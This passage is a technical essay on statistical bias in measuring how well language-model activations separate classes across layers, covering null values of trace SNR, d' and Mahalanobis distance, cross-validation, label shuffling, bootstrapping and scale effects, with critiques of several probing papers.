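The signal-to-noise scores use squared distances or their square roots, so errors in either direction raise them. Suppose that, over many samples, the gap between two class means along some line is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The average gap is 0, but the average squared gap is 0.25. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) describes the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers measure distances between patterns of brain activity. The measured distance between two noisy patterns is always positive, even if the true distance is zero, and it grows with the noise.

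The size of the error follows from the variance of an average. With n independent examples, the mean of a class has a total variance of tr Σ/n. The difference between two sample means, Δ̂, contains the noise of both, so

expected ‖Δ̂‖² = ‖Δ‖² + (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂)/n

Dividing by tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ gives

expected trace SNR ≈ true trace SNR + 1/n

With n examples per class, the null value is about 1/n in any number of dimensions, because the total variance cancels. It is 0.004 with 250 examples per class and 0.033 with 30. The examples must be independent, but they don't need to be normally distributed.

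The number of dimensions does affect how much the score varies around 1/n from sample to sample. For normal classes with the same covariance, the standard deviation is √(2/effective dimension) times the null value. This is 20 per cent of the null value when the effective dimension is 50, and 100 per cent when it is 2.

### Null values for d' and the Mahalanobis distance

D-prime has a much larger null value when the same examples determine both the direction and the score. Suppose the two classes have the same true mean and the noise is equal in 50 independent directions. With n examples per class, the sample means typically differ by √(2/n) standard deviations along each direction, or 0.26 when n is 30. The difference-of-means direction combines all 50 chance gaps, so by Pythagoras the gap along it is √50 times as large, or 1.8 standard deviations.

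For unequal noise, the squared score is ‖Δ̂‖⁴ / (Δ̂ᵀΣΔ̂). When the classes do not differ, ‖Δ̂‖² averages 2 tr Σ/n, and Δ̂ᵀΣΔ̂ averages 2 tr(Σ²)/n. Since tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, the effective dimension takes the place of the 50 directions:

null d' ≈ √(2 × effective dimension / n)

With an effective dimension of 50 and labels that carry no information, the apparent d' is 0.63 for 250 examples per class, which the Gaussian formula converts to an AUROC of 0.67. For 30 examples per class, the apparent d' is 1.8 and the AUROC is 0.90. Hundia and colleagues and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compute d' on the same activations used to build the steering vector, so their values include this kind of bias.

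The Mahalanobis distance has a further problem. It rescales the noise to be equal in every direction, so the chance gap along a nearly empty direction counts as much as the gap along a wide one. With p coordinates and a known covariance, the null value of the squared distance would be 2p/n. In practice, the covariance is also an estimate. Along some directions, the sample variance happens to be too small, and dividing by it exaggerates the gap. For normal classes with the same covariance,

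null squared Mahalanobis distance = (2p/n) × v / (v − p − 1), where v = 2n − 2

Here v is the number of independent deviations available for estimating the covariance. With p = 50 and n = 30, v is 58 and the second factor is 58/7, or about 8.3. The squared distance then averages 27.6, and a distance of √27.6 ≈ 5.3 corresponds to an accuracy above 99 per cent.

| Score | Null value | 250 examples per class | 30 examples per class |
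|---|---|---|---|
| Trace SNR | 1/n | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| d' along the fitted difference of means | √(2 × effective dimension / n) | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | (2p/n) × v / (v − p − 1) | 0.45 | 27.6 |

The last two columns assume an effective dimension of 50 for d' and 50 coordinates for the Mahalanobis distance.

Here p is the number of values in each activation, and v is the total number of examples in the two classes minus 2. The mean Mahalanobis distance is not finite once p reaches v − 1, and the sample covariance has no inverse once p exceeds v. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a finite mean requires at least 2,050 examples per class.

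### Classes of different sizes

When the classes have different sizes, each contributes its own error. If S_A and S_B are their covariances,

bias in the squared distance = tr(S_A)/n_A + tr(S_B)/n_B

Suppose one class has 33 examples and the other has 526. If both are equally scattered, the null trace SNR is (1/33 + 1/526)/2, or about 0.016. If nearly all the variance is in the smaller class, the null approaches 1/33, or about 0.03. Xu's trace SNR of 0.275 came from classes of these sizes, so the correction would lower it only to about 0.25.

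Adding examples to the larger class has a limited benefit. If the classes are equally scattered, it can't reduce the bias in the squared distance by more than half, and going from 33 examples in each class to 33 and 526 already comes close to that limit. Halving the bias can matter a lot when the smaller class has five examples, but it matters less when that class has 100, because the bias is already small. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found a similar pattern for trained probes. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negatives raised the average AUROC of its five best probes by 0.045 on a spam dataset and 0.055 on MASK, another dataset. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

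A direction can also look stable because a researcher has resampled only one of the two groups of examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. They kept the concept images fixed, drew new random images for each run and proved that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. This variance is the second term in the formula above. The first term, which comes from the concept images, can still be substantial, since they note that a typical concept in one widely used collection has only about 50 images. Using more random images makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't correct the error caused by having so few concept images.

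### How the bias moves the peak

For classes of equal size, the bias of the trace SNR is the same at every layer, so it raises the whole layer profile without moving its peak. The bias of in-sample d' can shift the peak because it depends on effective dimension, which changes with depth. Li and colleagues report that in ResNet-50 the dimension of the image categories rises sharply in the early layers and falls in the last ones.

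If the mean difference lies along a direction of average variance, in the weighted sense used earlier, the bias simply adds to the squared score:

in-sample d'² ≈ true d'² + 2 × effective dimension / n

Consider a narrow layer with an effective dimension of 20 and a broad layer with an effective dimension of 100:

| | Narrow layer | Broad layer |
|---|---|---|
| True d' | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| In-sample d' with 50 examples per class | 1.75 | 2.24 |
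| In-sample d' with 500 examples per class | 1.53 | 1.18 |

With 50 examples per class, the worse layer has the higher score. With 500, the order is correct.

The other scores can have the same problem. With classes of 33 and 526 examples, the bias of the trace SNR can be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.03, depending on which class is more scattered at that layer. The bias of the Mahalanobis distance changes between layers if the researcher keeps enough principal axes to account for, say, 95 per cent of the variance, because the number of axes, p, then differs from layer to layer. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes an equivalent problem in brain imaging. When some conditions have noisier measurements than others, the bias creates differences between distances that are unrelated to how the brain represents the conditions.

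### More dimensions than examples

The earlier warning that a flat boundary can fit random labels perfectly is based on a 1965 result by the mathematician Thomas Cover. He counted the two-way labellings of a set of points that such a boundary can separate. His count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points that some boundary separates. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight shift will put the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise, it produces only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that produce two is the count for the same points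 in one dimension fewer. Repeating this step gives, for P points in d dimensions,

separable labellings = 2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, d)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Four points on a sheet of paper have 16 labellings, of which 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 are separable. If the points form a square, the other two are the exclusive-or pattern and its reverse.

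When P is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term, so all 2^P labellings are separable and perfect separation of the training data is no evidence that the layer represents the concept. When P is 2(d + 1), exactly half the labellings are separable, and for large d the fraction falls sharply near that value of P. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate about 98 per cent of the labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1 per cent of the labellings of 8,400.

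Researchers can reduce d by keeping only the leading principal axes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reduces 10,752 numbers per example, taken from three token positions, to 128 before fitting its probes to 2,000 examples. Almost no random labelling of 2,000 points is separable in 128 dimensions, but about 69 per cent of random labellings of 250 points would be. The 128 axes held only 52.7 per cent of the variance at layer 22, so discarding the other axes may remove part of the concept.

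### Subtracting the bias

The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected error. For the trace SNR, this means subtracting tr(S_A)/n_A + tr(S_B)/n_B from the squared distance before dividing by the total variance. When both classes have n examples, this lowers the score by 1/n. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, the correction is to multiply by (v − p − 1)/v and then subtract 2p/n. In the example with 30 examples and 50 coordinates, 27.6 × 7/58 is 3.33, and subtracting 100/30 leaves 0.

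Correcting for bias works less well for in-sample d', because its bias depends on the effective dimension, which small samples underestimate. If the true effective dimension is 50, the covariance from 30 examples per class gives only about 27. A correction based on that estimate removes little more than half of the bias.

### Cross-validated distances

Another remedy removes the bias without estimating it. The researcher splits the examples into two halves, computes the difference between the class means in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences. Each difference is the true Δ plus an error. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their dot product averages zero instead of adding a positive bias, and the expected result is ‖Δ‖².

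Suppose the difference is (0.6, −0.4) in the first half and (−0.3, −0.5) in the second. Over the whole sample it is (0.15, −0.45), and its squared length is 0.225. The dot product of the differences in the two halves is −0.18 + 0.20 = 0.02. These differences are nearly perpendicular, so the cross-validated distance is close to zero.

*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes that the estimates fall symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero. About half of them are therefore negative, and a researcher should keep these negative values because replacing them with zero would make the average positive again.

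Splitting adds random error. The variance formula of Diedrichsen and colleagues implies that, when the classes do not differ, the standard deviation of the estimate from two halves is 41 per cent larger than that of the bias-subtracted estimate. With more folds, the researcher multiplies the difference in each fold by the average difference in the others, then averages over folds. The standard deviation is then only 12 per cent larger with five folds and 5 per cent larger with ten. With 30 examples per class, an effective dimension of 50 and five folds, the standard deviation of the corrected trace SNR is about 0.007, so a value of 0.005 could not be distinguished from zero. Under the formula, the variance also grows with the true distance, so the estimates tend to be least precise near the peak of a layer profile.

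The same method gives a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance if the researcher first rescales the activations by the within-class covariance. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) compared such distances with classifier accuracy in simulations and four brain-imaging datasets. The distances were substantially more reliable, partly because accuracy counts each example only as right or wrong, however far it lies from the decision boundary.

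### Shrinking the covariance

Cross-validation does not make a covariance matrix invertible. The usual solution is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with a simpler matrix. Diedrichsen and colleagues use the diagonal of the sample covariance:

shrunk covariance = h × diagonal + (1 − h) × sample covariance

Setting h = 0 changes nothing, while h = 1 removes all the correlations. Values around 0.4 reportedly usually work well for brain scans, but language-model activations may need a different value.

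At layer C, where both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3.6, h = 0.4 reduces the covariance to 2.16. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the shrunk matrix is 1.19, compared with a true value of 2.29. The direction computed from that matrix subtracts 0.54 times the vertical number instead of 0.9 times, but the actual d' along it is still 1.77. It therefore makes sense to use the shrunk covariance to choose a direction, then measure d' along that direction on other examples.

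### Scoring held-out projections

For any fitted direction, it is useful to compute the direction from one part of the data, project the remaining examples onto it and compute d' or AUROC from those projections. The gap between the class means must keep its sign, because taking the absolute value would reintroduce a positive bias. If the classes are in the wrong order on the new examples, d' is negative and the AUROC is below 0.5.

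*To See or To Please* (2026) tested held-out scoring with random labels on three models that process images and text. For each layer, it randomly labelled 1,000 activations, reduced them to 128 dimensions and trained a probe with five-fold cross-validation. No layer of any model had a held-out accuracy above 0.53. By the Mahalanobis formula, fitting and testing the best linear rule on the same 1,000 examples would give an apparent accuracy of about 0.65.

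Held-out scores have the opposite bias from in-sample ones, because a direction estimated from few examples is imperfect. Under the same assumption about the mean difference as before,

held-out d' ≈ true d'² / in-sample d'

With 50 training examples per class, the narrow layer therefore has a held-out d' of 2.25/1.75 ≈ 1.29, and the broad layer has 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45. The order is correct again, but both values are below the true ones of 1.5 and 1, and the broad layer's value is further below. Held-out d' is the right score for someone who will build a detector from those examples. The cross-validated distance is better for describing how separable the classes really are, because it is not lower for a layer that is hard to learn from.

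### When examples are not independent

All of these formulas use n for the number of independent examples, which can be far smaller than the number of activations. Suppose each prompt appears in m rewordings, all in the same class, and the correlation between the activations of two rewordings is ρ. Then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each class has 250 examples, they might be five rewordings of each of 50 prompts. With a correlation of 0.8 between rewordings of the same prompt, the effective n is about 60 per class. This raises the null trace SNR from 0.004 to 0.017, and the null d' for an effective dimension of 50 from 0.63 to 1.3. In the cities example, the effective n was close to the 10 cities per class rather than the 500 statements.

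Matched pairs, by contrast, usually lower the null trace SNR. If the two members of a pair share a prompt, the prompt's contribution appears in both class means and cancels in their difference. The null value becomes (1 − r)/n, where r is the covariance within pairs divided by the variance within classes. For the earlier pairs, with variance 4 and covariance 3.5, r is 0.875, so the null value is an eighth of its value without pairing.

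Yes/No datasets are an exception, because the answer word pushes the two activations in a pair in opposite directions and r can be negative. If a coin toss decides which answer matches the behaviour in each pair, the null value can approach 2/n. Making Yes the matching answer in exactly half the pairs removes this error, and each split of the data should keep the same balance.

Related examples also have to stay in the same half of a split. If one rewording of a question is in the training half and another is in the test half, their errors are similar, and the product of the two halves' errors no longer averages zero. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* avoids this by keeping all examples based on the same question in the same fold.

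### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels gives a null value for any score, even when there is no formula for that value. At each layer, the researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole procedure and records the score. Many shuffles give a distribution of null scores for that layer. For a probe scored on held-out examples, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels in each fold and leaves the activations and test labels unchanged.

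The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of B shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 20 shuffles and notes that its p-value therefore can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.001.

A researcher who reports the best layer's AUROC needs a baseline higher than 0.5. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for probes trained on real labels. But in one case, the best layer reached 0.622 with shuffled labels.

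The shuffle must also preserve the structure of the data. In the cities example, shuffling the labels of individual statements would give a null trace SNR of about 1/500 = 0.002, and the 0.11 from randomly labelled cities would look like strong evidence. Shuffling labels between whole cities gives the correct baseline. For matched pairs, the equivalent is to swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length and other surface features. If the real labels still score higher, those features can't easily explain the difference.

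Some other controls don't provide a null value. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also projects the activations onto 64 random directions, but notes that the projected activations still contain information about the labels, so this control measures the effect of compression.

A layer can also beat the shuffled baseline without the network having learned anything about the concept, because even random weights preserve much of the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore compares trained models with 100 copies that have new random weights. In one experiment, every layer of the trained model scored far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In another, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. Shuffling is enough to test whether a probe can read the label, but a researcher needs the random copies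 to show that training made it readable.

### Bootstrapping by prompt

A bootstrap estimates how much the observed score depends on the choice of prompts, whereas shuffling estimates what the score would be without a real difference. The researcher draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, the sample also includes all its rewordings and, if it belongs to a pair, the other member. The researcher computes the scores at every layer from the same draw, then repeats the process with new draws, perhaps 1,000 times.

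Using the same draw at every layer allows direct comparison between layers. If layer 14 scores higher than layer 20 in only 70 per cent of the draws, its lead could easily be due to the choice of prompts. Drawing individual activations instead of whole prompts would treat rewordings of the same prompt as independent. In the example with five rewordings per prompt, the intervals would be about half as wide as they should be.

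A bootstrap adds to the bias rather than removing it. The resampled means scatter around the observed means just as the observed means scatter around the true ones, so the average resampled trace SNR is about 1/n above the observed score. When the classes do not differ and n is 30, the observed score averages 0.033 and the resampled scores average about 0.067. An interval made from the raw resampled scores will therefore exclude the true value of zero. For a cross-validated distance, splitting the prompts into halves before resampling within each half keeps copies of the same prompt from ending up in both.

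### How many examples give a stable direction?

The error in the class means also tilts the difference-of-means direction. For n independent examples per class, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is roughly

cosine ≈ √(n × trace SNR / (1 + n × trace SNR))

where the trace SNR is the true one. With a trace SNR of 0.25, 30 examples per class give a cosine of 0.94. With a trace SNR of 0.02, they give only 0.61, and 250 give 0.91. Bhattarai and Alhanai found the corresponding pattern in artificial activations with a known feature direction: the trace SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

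Joschka Braun tested convergence on real activations in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each of 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, he recorded 500 pairs of activations at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and computed a reference vector from all of them. He drew 25 random subsets of each size tested, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 by default.

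The test is somewhat too favourable because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If the activations contained no consistent difference, a subset of 150 pairs would still have a cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with the reference. The correction is small when the difference is real. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction. With 250 pairs from the same dataset, the cosine with the true direction would be about 0.95.

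Smaller samples are much less reliable. Braun and colleagues report that the variation among vectors from 5 to 30 examples was large enough to hide the differences between ways of writing the prompts. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated draws had a cosine above 0.99 with each other. Some of that agreement may come from overlap between the draws, since each dataset has only 1,000 examples. Computing one vector from each of two separate sets of pairs avoids the overlap. The cosine between the two vectors is then roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true direction, so a cosine of 0.86 between them would correspond to about 0.93 with the true direction.

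## Why do different scores peak at different layers?

Collecting more examples reduces sampling error, but two scores can still peak at different layers of the same network. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured separation in eight ways on the same inputs. They ran 51 short descriptions of depression symptoms through Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. Two psychiatrists had sorted the descriptions into three groups (mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality). At each layer, they computed a distance between every pair of descriptions, then divided the variation between groups by the variation within them.

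With the ordinary Euclidean distance and two related distances, this ratio peaked at layer 21. Rescaling every token's activation to length 1 beforehand moved all three peaks to layer 35. With cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), the peak was at layer 36 or 40. The model and texts were the same throughout, so the choice of distance and the rescaling must have moved the peak.

### Which changes leave a score the same

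We can predict such disagreements by applying the same simple change to every activation at a layer and seeing which scores it affects. The table covers five changes. The last, an invertible linear map, is any mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing that another linear map can undo.

| Score | Add a constant vector | Multiply by one factor | Rotate | Rescale single coordinates | Any invertible linear map |
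|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | Same | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine distance between class means | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Trace SNR | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| d' along the difference of means | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Silhouette score (Euclidean) | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

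None of these changes adds or removes information or affects the accuracy of the best linear probe. At the tall, narrow layer A, for example, dividing the vertical number by 10 raises the trace SNR from 0.02 to 1, but the best linear accuracy stays at 0.84.

Neighbouring layers of a real network differ in all these ways at once, as well as in how they arrange the classes. If a score is sensitive to one of these other differences, its change between layers partly reflects that difference and not only the arrangement of the classes.

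The scale of the activations can affect trained probes too, because most are trained with a penalty on large weights. If activations become ten times as large, the probe needs weights only a tenth as large to draw the same boundary, so the same penalty has less effect.

### Vectors grow with depth

Residual-stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer because each layer adds to the running total. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the total is L, so the length is about √L, or about 6 after 36 layers. The length grows faster when the added vectors point in similar directions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that early in training, the length can grow roughly in proportion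 to the number of layers, which would give about 36 in this example.

Growth also depends on the network's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) measured the variance of the residual stream in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Its new design ended with 4 times the variance of a standard transformer and 14 times that of a design meant to limit growth, which corresponds to vectors about 2 and 3.7 times as long. Raw distances from models with different designs are therefore not comparable, even at the same depth.

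The raw distance between class means tends to grow with the overall scale of the activations. Part of this growth can be due to chance. The chance error in the squared distance is proportional to the variance, so if the variance grows 36-fold between two layers, the distance due to chance grows 6-fold. The raw distance can therefore rise steadily across layers even when the labels are shuffled.

A larger raw difference between classes isn't necessarily easier for the model to use, because in most current transformers each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before processing it. If the whole vector doubles in length, including the part that distinguishes the classes, the rescaled vector in the next layer stays the same.

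### Does CLUE show that correctness is clearer in late layers?

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recognises correct solutions to mathematics problems from a model's activations. For each solution, it subtracts the activation at the start of the model's written reasoning from the activation at the end, at every layer. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. It then classifies a new solution as correct if its differences are closer to the correct average than to the incorrect one, using Euclidean distance averaged over all layers.

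On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the method correctly classified 80.9 per cent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions, compared with 58.6 per cent for GPT-4o judging the final answers. Liang and colleagues also plot the distance between the two averages at each layer. This distance rises and usually peaks in the final layers, so they conclude that there are "stronger correctness signals at deeper layers".

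The plotted distance is not divided by any measure of scatter, so vectors that grow longer from layer to layer could produce the same curve. With samples this large, that is a bigger concern than chance differences between the means. Suppose the averages are 2 apart at an early layer and 12 apart at a late one. If the standard deviation along the line between them grows from 1 to 6, d' is 2 at both layers and the signal is no stronger. If it grows only from 1 to 3, d' doubles to 4 and the signal is stronger. The conclusion that the signal gets stronger would need d' on held-out solutions to rise towards the last layers too. The accuracy of the nearest-average rule at each layer would also be a fair test, because multiplying both distances by the same factor doesn't change which is smaller.

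Two-dimensional plots of a shallow, a middle and the final layer provide some other evidence. Correct and incorrect solutions overlap in the shallow layer and form distinct clusters in the final one, a pattern that enlarging all the activations wouldn't create. However, the plots show only the two directions with the most variance, and a probe might find a clear difference in the shallow layer along some other direction.

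Vectors that grow from layer to layer affect the classifier as well as the plot. Suppose a solution is 1.0 from the correct average and 1.5 from the incorrect one at an early layer, but 30 and 29 from them at a late layer. The distances averaged over the two layers are 15.5 and 15.25, so the method classifies the solution as incorrect, even though it is much closer to the correct average at the early layer and only about 3 per cent closer to the incorrect one at the late layer. Dividing each layer's distances by a typical distance at that layer would change the classification to correct.

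In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) found a similar curve when they compared activations for questions at different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking tasks from simple recall upwards. The raw distance between neighbouring levels kept growing with depth, and they also take this to mean that later layers actively amplify the distinctions. As they point out, the result can't be an artefact of a classifier, since they measured the distance without one, but it could still be an artefact of scale.

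Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, used three measures to choose layer 32 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. Two of them, the average and the smallest distance between category means, increase as the vectors get longer. The third, the silhouette score, doesn't depend on the vectors' overall scale, so it provides most of the evidence for the choice.

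The silhouette score can also move in the opposite direction from a raw distance. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) used text labelled with the Big Five personality traits and found that the silhouette score was highest in the shallow and middle layers and tended to fall after that, while the average distance within each group grew. The paper computed both measures after reducing the activations to a few dimensions with UMAP, which preserves neighbours better than distances, so the growth isn't simply due to longer vectors.

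### A shared offset hides differences from cosine distance

Cosine distance depends on anything that all the activations have in common, though not on the length of the vectors. Suppose the class means are (10, 1) and (10, −1). They are 2 apart but point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine distance is only 0.02. Without the shared 10, the means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are still 2 apart but point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, the maximum.

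For two class means of equal length, with a gap g between them and a midpoint at distance m from the origin,

cosine distance = 2g² / (4m² + g²)

When the offset m is much larger than the gap g, the cosine distance is about g²/(2m²). Doubling the offset then cuts the distance to a quarter, even though the points' relative positions don't change.

This matters for a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, in which Cappelli recommends reading activations at the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream. Activations are usually read from the residual stream after the layer. Cappelli compared the two using eight harmful questions, such as how to make a bomb, and eight harmless ones. At layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, the cosine distance between the class means was 0.0632 in the residual stream and 0.3924 at the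 MLP output, a 6.2-fold gain. The gain was 2.0-fold to 3.9-fold in the other five models listed. Cappelli attributes it to the residual stream mixing the signal with noise from everything the model has processed.

A shared offset could produce the same numbers without any difference in noise. The formula gives a gap of 0.36 times the offset in the residual stream and 0.99 times the offset at the MLP output. If the gap is equally large in both places, an offset 2.7 times as large in the residual stream is enough to explain the 6.2-fold difference. That offset would affect neither trace SNR nor a probe.

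Chance is another possible explanation, because each class has only eight questions. If the labels are random and the total variance of each class equals the squared length of the offset, the average cosine distance is about 0.11. If the variance is a tenth as large, the average is about 0.012. Two places in the same layer could therefore differ ninefold even if neither distinguishes harmful questions from harmless ones.

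Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine distance doesn't solve the problem when the two classes are the same size. The class means become Δ/2 and −Δ/2, which always point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance is 2 at every layer, even for random labels. It is better to use a score that the offset doesn't affect, such as d' on held-out questions, or to train probes at both places on a few hundred questions and compare their AUROC. The post reports neither, and the code printed with it reads only the outputs of whole layers, so it can't reproduce the comparison.

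The MLP output might still be the better place for a probe, since it could present the stream's information in a form that is easier to read, but cosine distance alone can't establish this.

### Outlier coordinates

A few coordinates in a language model's activations can be far larger than the rest. For example, Li and Subramani report values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If such a coordinate is constant across inputs, it acts as a shared offset, which lowers cosine distance but not trace SNR. If it varies, it adds to the noise in trace SNR.

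Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one with a variance of 10,000 and the rest with a variance of 1. The outlier raises the total variance from 4,096 to 14,095, which divides the trace SNR by 3.4. It also reduces the effective dimension from 4,096 to about 2. If the classes don't differ on that coordinate and it is uncorrelated with the others, a probe can give it zero weight without losing accuracy. In a network where outliers appear only in the middle layers, trace SNR could dip there and peak on either side, while the accuracy of the best probe stays level.

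In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) divides the distance between class means by the within-class spread, because raw distance is misleading when the spread varies between layers. This score equals √(2 × trace SNR), so it always peaks at the same layer as the trace SNR. Henry acknowledges that a few outlying "rogue dimensions" can dominate the spread.

Probes based on the difference of means are much more vulnerable to outlier coordinates than other linear probes. Suppose that in the same example the class means are 4 apart, with the difference spread evenly over the ordinary coordinates, so the true d' is 4. With 100 training examples per class, the estimated means typically differ by about 14 on the outlier coordinate by chance. The estimated direction therefore points mostly along that coordinate, and d' along this direction is about 0.01 on new inputs. If every coordinate had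 a variance of 1, d' would be about 1.6. The outlier thus reduces the probe's accuracy from about 79 per cent to 50 per cent.

Averaging over tokens can turn a constant outlier into a variable one. In many models, the largest values occur on the first token of the text. If a coordinate is 8,000 there and close to zero everywhere else, its average is about 800 for a text of 10 tokens and 400 for one of 20. The average therefore varies with the length of the text, and it helps to separate the classes if one class has longer texts. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by discarding each text's opening marker before averaging.

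### Standardising and whitening

Standardising each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 removes shared offsets, differences in scale between layers and the influence of single outlier coordinates. It takes only one pass through the data. In the example with one outlier, it restores the trace SNR almost completely.

Standardising also has drawbacks. It gives a coordinate that barely varies as much influence as any other, even if the variation is only rounding error. If the standard deviation covers both classes together, as in LayerNavigator and the GDV, dividing by it shrinks the coordinates that separate the classes best. For a coordinate with a d' of 4, the variance over both classes is five times the variance within each class. Standardising also leaves correlations between coordinates in place, so it can't remove a high-variance direction that runs diagonally across many of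 them. And because it treats each coordinate separately, the result no longer stays the same when the activations are rotated first.

Whitening applies the rescaling used in the Mahalanobis distance M to the activations themselves. If the classes have the same covariance, the distance between the class means and d' then both equal M, and the trace SNR equals M²/(2p), where p is the number of coordinates. These three scores therefore peak at the same layer after whitening, provided p is the same at every layer.

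Estimating the covariance is a problem here, as it is for the Mahalanobis distance. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while 600 activations contain only about 2.5 million numbers. Shrinking the covariance helps. Keeping only the leading principal axes also helps, but it discards the low-variance directions, which is risky. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that, across eighteen models, disrupting the large, low-variance part of the residual stream changed the generated text.

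Some papers instead rescale each activation separately. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) applies layer normalisation before its probes, which gives every activation a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across its own coordinates. This removes differences in scale between layers, but also differences in length between inputs. If the activations of both classes point the same way and differ only in length, the rescaling erases the distinction. It also doesn't fix outlier coordinates, because a coordinate that dominates an activation still dominates it afterwards.

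### Comparing profiles from language models

Profiles reported for language models have quite different shapes:

| Work | What the score measures | Shape of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Average performance on 32 text-embedding tasks | Often best near the middle, 2 to 16 per cent above the last layer |
| *Emotion2Skill* | Accuracy on 27 emotions, without a trained probe | Best at layer 24 of 36 in one model and 26 of 40 in another |
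| Kim and Lee | Accuracy of a trained probe on five languages | Close to guessing at the embedding, then high and nearly flat in most models |

The peaks differ partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Identifying a text's language is easy because almost every word is a clue, while judging which of 27 emotions a text expresses is hard even for people. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites Jin and colleagues' results as evidence that complex abstractions need deeper layers than simple tasks.

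However, accuracy on an easy task can also look flat across layers because it has reached its ceiling. If d' at four layers is 5, 7, 9 and 6, the accuracies are all above 99 per cent, and the peak is hard to see. If d' for a harder concept is a fifth as large at each layer, the accuracies are 69, 76, 82 and 73 per cent, and the peak is obvious. Kim and Lee's curves therefore don't show that the separation between languages stays constant with depth. Measuring d' on the same activations would help settle the question.

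Their curves are also less uniform than their summary suggests. Accuracy averaged over layers and languages was 92.9 to 96.2 per cent in five of the six models but 85.5 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, where accuracy on Chinese was 59.2 per cent at the last layer. They state that accuracy exceeds 90 per cent in all six models at every layer after the embedding.

In Kim and Lee's profile, accuracy jumped from an average of about 20 per cent at the embedding, which is chance for five languages, to between 93 and almost 100 per cent after the first layer, partly because they read only the final token. At the embedding, that token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, and the token is often just a full stop. The first layer can copy information from earlier words into that vector. If they had averaged over all the tokens, a probe could probably have recognised the language from the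 embeddings, and the jump would have been much smaller.

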